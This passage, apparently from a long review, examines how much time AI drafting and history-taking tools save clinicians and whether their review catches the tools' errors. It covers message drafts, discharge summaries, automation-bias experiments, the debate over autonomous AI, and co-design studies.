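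*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a later study in which clinicians' turnaround time rose after they adopted a drafting tool, even though they replied faster when they used a draft. Their after-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. If so, comparing replies with and without a draft overstates the tool's benefit, and overall turnaround time is the better guide to its effect.

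The time it takes to correct an AI-written message depends on the type of message. Poursoltan and colleagues studied how physicians edited these messages and how long the edits took. According to Xi's (2026) summary of their work in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could probably reduce the scheduling edits by connecting the tool to its appointment calendar or giving those messages to office staff. The clinical interpretations are harder to hand over because they need a physician's judgment.

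Timothy Burdick's team at Dartmouth is developing a tool that drafts messages to patients. Physicians working with the team say the drafts save them about 25% of their time on short messages. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick says that a physician who has to edit 75% of a draft may take longer than if they had written the message from scratch. He guesses that the share needing edits must fall below 30% before drafts help substantially.

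Researchers like to measure editing because they can do it without timing the work. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much editing a draft would need in its content and themes. Such a measure captures p × F but leaves out R. The physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study changed far less than 30% of their reports and still reported no time saving, so light editing alone does not show that a draft saved time.

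*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-written replies, many of which used GPT-4, a very old OpenAI model. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians still felt the drafts reduced their burden.

### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay for the doctors who take over. AI could save more time on a discharge summary than on a short message, because the summary takes longer to write. April Liang, a Stanford physician, estimates in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that writing one takes 15 to 30 minutes.

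Liang and colleagues tested MedAgentBrief, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025. Each night it drafted a summary for every patient from the doctors' notes, refined the draft, checked it for invented facts and linked each statement to its source. The 11 doctors received the drafts by email every morning and could ignore them. They used AI text for 57% of the 384 patients who went home.

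The doctors believed they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, but the record's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Only seven doctors had earlier timings for comparison. Five became up to 2.9 minutes faster, and two became up to 1.5 minutes slower. The overall change was not statistically significant.

The logs may miss some of the time the drafts saved and some of the time they took. They record only the time a doctor spends in the discharge summary itself, which was typically about 11 minutes before the pilot. Liang's 15 to 30 minutes presumably includes reading the rest of the record, and a good draft could shorten that reading without changing the logged time. The logs also leave out the time doctors spent reading the drafts in their email. MedAgentBrief produced 1,274 drafts for the 384 patients, more than three each, and a doctor who read them all would have spent a lot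 of unrecorded time on drafts that the next morning's version replaced.

A Dutch hospital ran a similar pilot without measuring time. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) report that 21 residents and 4 physician assistants generated 379 drafts in nine weeks. The clinicians copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify AI-written content in only 29.1% of the final letters. The clinicians may have spent time rewriting much of what they copied, though 86.9% of them said the tool reduced their documentation time. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that future studies will need to measure documentation time.

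### Why drafts feel faster than they are

Clinicians' impressions and the logs often disagree, as these results for visit notes and discharge summaries illustrate:

| Tool | Measured time | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla (Lukac and colleagues) | 9.5% less per note | Task load 31.7 points lower out of 400, just short of significance |
| DAX (Lukac and colleagues) | No significant change | Task load 39.9 points lower out of 400 |
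| MedAgentBrief (Stanford) | Three minutes less per summary at best | More than 10 minutes saved per summary; lower burnout |
| Dutch discharge tool (Nadalini and colleagues) | Not measured | Less documentation time, according to 86.9% |

DAX saved no significant time but reduced the doctors' task load at least as much as Nabla did. The doctors reported their task load in a four-item questionnaire about how demanding the work felt.

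Another scribe pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found the same mismatch between reported and measured savings. The logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week, but most of the clinicians reported saving hours each week just on work outside clinic time. The log figure covers only the 45 heaviest users out of 79 clinicians. They probably saved more than the rest, so the true gap may be even wider.

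One explanation is that correcting a text is less tiring than starting with a blank page. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the MedAgentBrief researchers, who favour this explanation and call the effect "cognitive offloading". But their evidence is mixed. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the fall in NASA Task Load Index scores, from 57.5 to 52.3, was not significant. Three of the ten doctors who answered reported more cognitive load than before.

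Doctors' expectations may explain some of the relief. Doctors know whether they have an AI tool, and those who have waited years for help with paperwork may rate their work more favorably once they get it. The MedAgentBrief pilot had no control group, so the doctors' burnout could also have fallen for unrelated reasons. The UCLA trial's lower task load is more convincing because the trial had a control group, but the doctors in that group knew they didn't have the tool.

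The relief is probably real to some extent, and it is valuable if it keeps doctors from leaving, but it does not create time for more appointments. The MedAgentBrief researchers warn in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) that a hospital may remove the benefit if it adds patients to the schedule because its doctors feel less burdened.

### Which errors take longest to find

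How long a careful check takes depends on what the clinician is looking for. An invented fact is fairly quick to find if the draft links each statement to its source, because the source will not support it. A wrong dose is just as quick to check against the medication list, but it is easier to overlook because it can look plausible. For example, a draft might give a patient's blood thinner as 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg, and both are real doses.

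A single wrong word can have the same effect. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate. A cardiologist who believed the summary might consider replacing the valve too soon. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often replaced definite statements about a diagnosis or its cause with more cautious ones.

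Omissions take the longest to find, because there is no sentence in the draft to check and the clinician has to read the whole source. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements, each linked to its source. If checking each one takes 15 seconds, the clinician can check them all in 10 minutes. But if the notes behind the draft run to 6,000 words, reading them to look for omissions takes about 25 minutes at an ordinary speed, which is as long as many doctors need to write the summary themselves.

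Omissions were also the most common error in MedAgentBrief's drafts. The Stanford doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented facts in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm. These rates may be too favourable, because only 12 of the 100 were drafts the doctors had decided not to use. As at Davis, the doctors could also report only the omissions they noticed.

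Some of the omissions were unavoidable because the tool worked overnight from the doctors' notes. According to epocrates, the missing items included events that happened after the draft was written and test results stored outside the notes. Others were details that the model did not identify as important. A doctor can quickly check for recent events and test results, but the overlooked details could be anywhere in the record.

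An omission can also make a true statement misleading. One MedAgentBrief draft correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have concluded that the infection still needed treating. The reviewing doctor rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, though two independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

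Older error rates are mainly of historical interest. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays from 2019 to 2022. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, quotes their conclusion that the AI's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, and more likely to contain errors. Models have improved greatly since then, and since the Gemini model that Stanford used. Better models should leave out fewer important details, but they can't include test results missing from the records they are given.

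### The price of checking only part of a report

Since full verification takes so long, Zhang and colleagues argue that AI reports will save time only if clinicians can safely check less. PreA's specialists saved time by spending only 15 seconds on each report.

Checking only part of a report leaves some errors in the patient's record. If a report has 40 statements and 2% are wrong on average, it will contain an average of 0.8 errors, and more than half of such reports will contain at least one. If the clinician checks a random half of the statements and catches every error among them, an average of 0.4 errors per report will remain, and about one report in three will enter the record with at least one error. A clinic that signs 20 such reports a day would miss about eight errors.

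At 15 seconds per statement, a clinician who checks only half the statements saves 5 minutes per report. The clinician would find one error for every 12.5 minutes spent checking the other half. That seems a poor use of a doctor's time if most errors are misspelt names or wrong dates, but an excellent one if they are wrong doses. If one error in 20 could seriously harm a patient, finding each such error would take a little over four hours of extra checking.

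Clinicians who check only half of a report can leave fewer errors unchecked by choosing which half. If the half they checked contained 80% of the errors, 0.16 errors per report would go unchecked, compared with 0.4 if they chose at random. They could always verify drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up plans, and skip statements such as the patient's occupation. The tool could also flag the statements with the lowest confidence, but this helps only if its confidence predicts its accuracy. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence did not distinguish its good lists of diagnoses from its bad ones.

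A second AI could do some of the checking. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a "jury" of language models that judges whether a summary contains the facts it should, and concludes that the jury can reliably replicate experts' judgments. *OmitEHR* (2026) focuses on detecting omissions. If such checkers work well on real records, they could save more time than improving the drafts further, because they would reduce R. But they would also raise false alarms, and the doctor would have to go back to the record for each one.

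Zhang and colleagues suggest letting clinicians approve a report section by section and check less as a tool proves accurate. Better models would then finally save substantial time. If only 0.2% of statements were wrong, checking half the statements would leave, on average, one unchecked error in every 25 reports. Many clinicians might accept that for routine letters. But these figures cover only the statements in the report, so a clinic would have to count omissions separately by having someone read the full record for a sample of patients.

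## When clinicians trust the tool and whether their checks catch its errors

Clinicians can safely check less of an AI tool's work only if they notice its errors, and in experiments they often did not. In one study, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the right ones. In another, most primary care doctors let through errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Some authors argue that human review will soon make medical AI less accurate.

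### How clinicians come to trust a tool

Two recent studies describe how this trust develops. Both tested decision aids, which interpret data a clinic already has, so neither covers an AI that questions patients or records their heartbeats.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy clinic. The screeners read each applicant's questionnaires and decide whether to invite the person to an interview. The AI, a small neural network called PrISM, uses the same questionnaires to predict which of the clinic's four treatments the person needs (depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia). The five psychologists tried PrISM on invented patients while thinking aloud.

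Their trust developed in stages. They hoped the tool would speed up routine screening, worked out how it reached its predictions, considered the risks of relying on it, and then decided when to use it. Throughout, they compared its predictions with their own opinions. One screener said their trust grew "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong.

That worry is reasonable, because Kelly and colleagues developed the model from the records of 1,068 earlier applicants and counted the treatment the clinic's psychologists had chosen for each as the correct answer. When a screener agrees with the model, that therefore shows mainly that the model imitates the clinic well. If the psychologists tend to miss a condition, the model probably will too.

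The tool did help with one patient, who had low scores on every questionnaire but had answered yes to a question about having a phobia. Several screeners noticed this answer only when the AI listed it as the main reason for its prediction.

The screeners would let the tool send clear cases straight to an interview, but not reject anyone. They wanted it to take suicide risk into account and to read what applicants had written in their own words, which PrISM could not do. Four of the five already used generative AI in their private lives, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that more sceptical clinicians might have judged the tool more harshly.

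In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. Their tool, AICare, estimates a patient's risk from past health records, charts how the risk has changed and lists the factors behind it. The researchers concluded that clinicians built trust by repeatedly checking the tool's reasoning against their own. Disagreeing with the tool did not necessarily reduce clinicians' trust if the evidence on the screen was plausible, but they quickly rejected predictions that contradicted established medical knowledge.

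Senior clinicians checked much more than junior ones. In screen recordings, seniors hovered over points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and compared past trends with the patient's current state an average of 1.7 times, versus 0.4 for juniors. Juniors finished about a third faster with the tool than without it, while seniors took slightly longer. Only three juniors had usable recordings, so these differences may not hold in a larger group.

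AICare made the clinicians more confident and reduced their mental effort, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. Eight nephrology clinicians assessed 72.5% of cases correctly with the tool and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pakianathan and colleagues likewise found that people who had more trust in AI summaries of wearable data tended to be more confident in their exercise plans, but the researchers did not measure whether the plans were better.

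Many developers try to earn trust by having the tool explain its predictions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An explanation can therefore increase trust in a tool without making it safer to use.

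Clinicians also find it harder to check a tool against their own judgement when the AI has collected the data. The Danish screeners had the same questionnaires as the model and could form their own opinion, but Ruth's cardiologist has only the history the chatbot took. If that history is coherent and fits the suggested diagnosis, the cardiologist will probably agree with the diagnosis and trust the chatbot a little more, even if the history is incomplete.

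### Whether clinicians reject advice they trust less

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and behaviour. Fifty-nine nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through an online survey panel, each read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

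For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. After submitting their answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost ten points.

Participants gave wrong recommendations trust scores about 0.8 points lower than correct ones. But they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation.

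Two things could explain why participants accepted so much advice that they trusted less on average. Some may have doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Or half of them may have spotted the error and given a low rating while the other half noticed nothing and gave a normal one, which would also lower the average. Choudhury and colleagues caution that their results do not show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right, because clinicians who overlook errors need better evidence, while those who accept advice despite their doubts may need more time or an easier way to object.

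In exploratory analyses, participants' trust differed less between correct and wrong advice when they found the case difficult, and more when they had over ten years' experience. If these findings are right, clinicians' trust is least reliable as a sign that advice is correct when cases are difficult, which is when they most need help.

The experiment had other weaknesses. Nurses do not usually make such diagnoses, and nobody verified the participants' professional credentials. In a version of the task with a 45-second limit, the researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. With those answers excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice. However, these participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because more than half of the advice was wrong and they found this out case by case.

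A tool in a real clinic should be right much more often than the one in the experiment. Suppose it makes 950 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones, and clinicians reject the same share of each as in the experiment. They would stop 25 wrong recommendations but also reject about 156 correct ones, or about six for every error they stopped. Clinicians would probably reject less of everything if the tool were usually right, but the value of their review would still depend heavily on what happens after a rejection. A mistaken rejection adds a few minutes of work if the clinician takes a second look, but it harms the patient if the clinician chooses a worse treatment.

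### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, a kind of review many doctors now do every day. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to correct the errors adequately. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics.

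These doctors were working with fictitious patients. A doctor who knows the patient might remember a detail that contradicts the draft, and might be more careful when a mistake could hurt someone. But a doctor with a full inbox has less time than a volunteer in a study. The exercise also included only four errors, so the miss rate could be quite different for other kinds of mistake.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the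 cases.

The physicians who received some wrong suggestions scored 73.3% on average and the others scored 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The difference is 11.6 points, but the newsletter reports 14, which may be a statistically adjusted figure. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 23 points lower.

AI-Rx describes this as a reduction caused by exposure to AI, but both groups had AI suggestions. The physicians with wrong suggestions may have done worse because the errors misled them, or partly because they lacked the correct suggestions that helped the other group. Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group without AI to separate these effects.

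An experiment with mammograms has the same limitation, but its effect was much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested scores were all correct, to make the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

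| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only one mammogram in five correctly. They would very likely have done better without help, so the suggestions probably misled them. Experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. This fits with the AICare study, in which senior clinicians checked more thoroughly. A hospital could assign the review to its most experienced staff, but their time is the most expensive.

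Errors were far more common in these experiments (from 4 of 18 drafts to 11 of 21 recommendations) than they should be in a working clinic. Reviewers who rarely see errors may become less alert and miss an even larger share of them. But reviewers in a clinic have better ways to check, because they can open the patient's record or ask the patient. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. The PreA trial also took place in real clinics. Tao and colleagues found no sign that its specialists had copied the AI's assessments, but they did not test whether the specialists caught the AI's errors.

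A hospital could measure how often its own staff catch the tool's errors by planting errors in a few drafts each month. The software would have to stop any planted error that a clinician missed from reaching a patient or the record.

### The case against routine human review

A reviewer who misses errors and changes correct answers can make the final result worse than the AI's own. In a JAMA opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that this will soon be normal in much of medicine.

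The article claims that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It then argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, AI alone is also better than the two working together. It predicts that AI's lead will grow as the technology improves and physicians who rely on it lose their skills, and that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows by 2030.

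Review could lower accuracy if reviewers spoil more correct answers than they fix wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects two of its five errors but spoils three of its correct answers reduces the score to 94. To improve accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct any given wrong answer as to spoil any given right one. If the AI were right in only 80 cases, the reviewer would have to be more than four times as likely. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless reviewers also become more selective about what they change.

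*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which collaboration improved results where humans were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. In one study of diagnosis, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. The g-AMIE trial is consistent with these findings, since doctors' edits lowered the quality of its diagnoses more often than they raised it. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

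The comparison of 92% with 76% provides little evidence about whether doctors would make a good AI report worse. The physicians in that study had to question GPT-4 themselves, and the researchers suspected that many did not know how to do it well. A doctor who reviews a finished report sees the AI's answer from the start. The study does show that giving doctors a chatbot may not help them much.

Epocrates also notes that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in it. The models in the studies are out of date, but that probably strengthens the article's case, because newer models are better.

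The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their preference does not show that a doctor's review makes the AI's answers more accurate.

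Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on a measurable step, such as choosing a test, does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomly assigned clinicians at 16 primary care facilities to work with or without a language model. According to Ranji, the AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

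The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's general point, but every patient in it saw a clinician, so it can't show whether AI would do better or worse without one. Ranji concludes that researchers should compare AI alone with supervised AI in real care and measure patients' health, safety and experience before anyone removes the clinician.

Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a reviewer makes three minor answers slightly worse but catches a heart attack the AI missed, the average score falls even though the reviewer may have saved a life. The experiments so far have included too few dangerous errors to show how often this happens.

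### What changes when the clinician or the AI goes first

How doctors and AI work together can make a large difference. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the cases and scoring from the study in which GPT-4 had scored 92%. They tested 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

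In one group, the AI analysed each case before the physician answered. In the other, physicians wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on each diagnosis. The physicians could then discuss the case with it and change their answers.

Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, and 87% was the average for the AI alone. The results with AI were as follows:

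| | Physician first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| Physicians who never discussed a case with the AI | 33% | 11% |
| Cases where the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |

Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI and did not differ significantly from each other. The AI alone was not significantly better than either group. This is a much better result for collaboration than 92% against 76%, but it doesn't refute Emanuel and colleagues, because the physicians added no measurable accuracy to the AI's own.

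Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to the patient, when they saw the AI's analysis before answering. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the analysis, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Most of the falls were small, and these physicians gained about eight points for every point they lost. Almost all participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, so their confidence would not have helped identify the answers that had become worse.

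The last row of the table shows a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. The researchers had instructed it to ignore the doctor's answers when it analysed the case, but its list was far more likely to include those answers if it had already received them. The sample was only 29 cases per group, but the difference is large. A doctor with the wrong diagnosis could easily mistake the repeated answer for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

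With AI-taken histories, doctors usually see the AI's suggested diagnoses before forming their own, because the suggestions arrive with the summary. Physicians in the trial who followed the AI usually benefited, but the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show that seeing the suggestions first is harmless. The mammogram experiment suggests that it would be harmful when the AI is wrong.

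A clinic could hide the AI's diagnoses until the doctor has read the history and noted an opinion. In the trial, noting an opinion first took physicians about one minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. That roughly equals or exceeds the time PreA saved its specialists per patient. The extra step may be worthwhile for complicated cases, but a busy clinic is unlikely to take it for everyone.

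### Checking only what the software flags

Selective verification saves time, but it requires a way to choose which cases to check. In the outpatient reception trial, software did this by flagging a voice chatbot's doubtful replies for a nurse. Among the 2,164 patients in the analysis, it missed six of the 40 uncertain or potentially harmful replies (15%). With only 40 such replies, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. El Arab and colleagues also note that the analysis did not account for each nurse seeing many patients, so the trial's other results may be less certain than they look.

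PrISM, the Danish screening tool, measures the uncertainty of each prediction by making it 100 times, leaving out a random 5% of the network each time. It plots the 100 probabilities, and a wider spread means more uncertainty. The screeners often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they understood the plots easily. They said they would let clear cases through and spend longer on the uncertain ones.

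This method measures how consistent the model's answers are, so a mistake the model makes 100 times appears certain. It also can't detect missing information. PrISM could consistently classify an applicant as having depression even though a psychologist would have rejected the application because of something the applicant wrote that PrISM couldn't read. The method would also show no uncertainty about a cold remedy that never came up in the conversation with Ruth's chatbot.

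Flags may also affect how carefully clinicians read everything else. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain. The clinicians may have stopped checking because the AI seemed so certain.

Despite these problems, checking only flagged cases could be safer than checking every case badly. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, 40 of which contain a serious error, and the software flags 34 of those 40. A doctor who reads all 1,000 reports but catches only 30% of the errors, about the same share as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, will catch 12. A doctor who reads only the flagged reports and catches 60% of their errors, because the flag shows where to look, will catch about 20. The 60% is an assumption, but anything above about 35% would beat the full review. A doctor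 who could catch 90% of the errors by reading everything would catch 36, more than even a perfect review of the flagged reports.

The hospital also needs to know how many errors the software misses. Someone could check a sample of the unflagged reports, but the sample would have to be large. If 900 reports are unflagged and six of them contain errors, a random sample of 100 will include none of the six about half the time. The hospital would need to check about 350 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if the reviewer recognises every error. A small clinic would have to combine its samples over several months.

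The screeners' refusal to let PrISM reject anyone suggests another way to choose what to check. If the AI wrongly sends an applicant to an interview, the psychologist there can correct the mistake, but nobody would meet an applicant it wrongly rejected. A clinic that uses a chatbot could likewise check less thoroughly when the patient is about to see a doctor who will ask about the same problem, and always check when the chatbot concludes that the patient doesn't need an appointment.

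## What specialists asked for in co-design studies

Clinicians in several specialties have helped design the tools whose output they will have to check. They asked for similar things: a short summary in a familiar format, access to the data behind it, and control over what the AI tells patients. Some of these requests conflict, and researchers have rarely tested whether meeting them helps clinicians catch more errors.

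### How a co-design study works

In a co-design study, researchers usually interview people about how they work now, then hold workshops in which participants sketch or criticise a design. The researchers then build a prototype and revise it after each round of comments. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *RECOVER* to design a voice chatbot that asks patients at home about their symptoms after surgery for cancers of the digestive system. The researchers interviewed five patients, then met five clinical staff (three doctors and two patient coordinators) in seven half-hour sessions over two months. The staff read test conversations and marked up drafts of the review screen, and the researchers revised the chatbot's instructions nine times.

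Co-design is good at finding problems that programmers would miss. The first version of the chatbot asked general questions, such as how the patient was feeling. The staff replaced these with 13 specific ones. One asks whether the patient has had black, tar-like stools, because blood in the stool can be a sign of a surgical complication.

Specialists' requests in co-design studies do not reliably predict what they will do in practice. A doctor who asks for a transcript in a workshop may never open it in a busy clinic. How researchers ask also affects the answers. Dangol, Lewis and colleagues (2025) showed two parents examples of what AI can do while piloting interviews about AI and speech therapy for *I want to think like an SLP*. The examples intimidated the parents and steered their suggestions, so the researchers left the examples out of the main study.

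Researchers can rely less on what people say by watching them work. In *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*, a study of an AI tool for early autism detection, research staff observed clinicians during toddlers' check-ups before interviewing them. The 17 sessions lasted about eight hours in total. Observation can reveal steps that clinicians take without thinking, but it can't show how they would use a tool that doesn't exist yet.

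Most of these studies are also small. Five staff from two cancer centres can point out a serious problem, but their agreement may reflect only how those two centres work.

### The interviews behind AMIE's review screen

Before building the screen for g-AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten outpatient doctors for an hour each. The doctors worked in fields such as family medicine, paediatrics, immunology and emergency medicine, and had between 6 and more than 30 years' experience. They spent the first half hour describing how they use patients' charts and take over a patient from a colleague.

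The researchers then asked them to imagine an AI that had questioned a patient and needed approval for its diagnosis and treatment plan, like a resident checking in by text. The doctors spent 20 minutes silently designing a screen for this task and then explained their designs. The final screen had four main features:

| Feature | Problem it addresses | What happened in the g-AMIE trial |
|---|---|---|
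| SOAP format | Doctors need to find the complaint and judge its severity quickly | Doctors liked it, but the Subjective section was often one long paragraph |
| Original transcript | A summary can omit or distort what the patient said | A doctor still missed the ibuprofen that one patient had mentioned |
| Editable sections | The doctor is responsible for the result and may disagree with the AI | Editing was tiring and made diagnoses worse more often than better |
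| Choice between sending the message and arranging a follow-up | The AI may not have collected enough information | Doctors wanted more options, such as ordering a test |

All ten doctors wanted the SOAP format, which matched their training, and the transcript. They planned to use the transcript to see which symptoms the patient had reported or denied, follow the AI's reasoning and work out what they still needed to ask. They also valued combining the note with test results and measurements from the patient's health record. The trial's screen showed only the conversation and what the AI had written about it.

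The choice between two actions came at least partly from the researchers, who told the doctors that they would either let the AI share its plan or step in and talk to the patient themselves. In their instructions, the researchers also assumed that the AI would suggest a diagnosis, so the interviews don't show whether the doctors would have preferred a patient history without one.

Every overseeing doctor in the trial used the same screen, so it is unclear which features helped. Vedadi and colleagues could have tested whether the transcript helped by hiding it in half of the cases and comparing how many of the AI's omissions the doctors caught with and without it.

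### How patients and clinicians shaped PreA

Tao and colleagues involved many more people in the design of PreA, the Chinese chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist. The first of two design cycles included 120 patients and carers, 38 nurses, 36 community health workers and 15 physicians from urban and rural areas of 11 provinces. The participants tested the chatbot for harmful, biased or otherwise unsuitable replies, and the researchers revised its instructions in response.

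In the second cycle, PreA talked to simulated patients. The researchers used language models to write 600 patient profiles based on real cases, and five clinicians checked that every profile was medically plausible. A second AI played the patients and imitated communication problems that participants had described in the first cycle. Experts scored PreA's performance, and any score below 3 out of 5 led to further changes.

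Participants wanted short conversations with the chatbot, PreA, so the researchers aimed for eight to ten exchanges. Primary care doctors suggested the most informative questions to ask, which roughly halved the length of consultations in pilot tests, to under four minutes. In response to participants, the researchers also made PreA simplify its language for people who read poorly and let carers share access.

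Primary care doctors most wanted help with problems that cross several specialties, while specialists emphasised evidence-based diagnostic reasoning. The researchers also learned in the workshops that ordinary clinic notes often omit patients' existing illnesses, so they made PreA's reports comprehensive. This made the reports harder to read in the 15 seconds that specialists later spent on each.

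The participants influenced what the trial measured. They considered saving time and coordinating care critical for adoption, and both became main outcomes. This may partly explain why the trial, which had more than 2,000 patients, did not count the AI's mistakes. Clinicians know what would persuade them to use a tool, but they may want to use one that is unsafe. Few of the participants were specialists who would receive the reports, since only 15 of the 209 were physicians and some of those worked in primary care.

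### Co-design compared with training on local consultations

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues compared PreA with a version they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 515 recorded consultations from clinics in the same provinces. These consultations were short, with averages from about one and a half to four minutes. Both versions questioned 300 simulated patients whom the researchers had not used to refine PreA. Experts then rated the reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them.

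| Part of the report | Co-designed version | Version also trained on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

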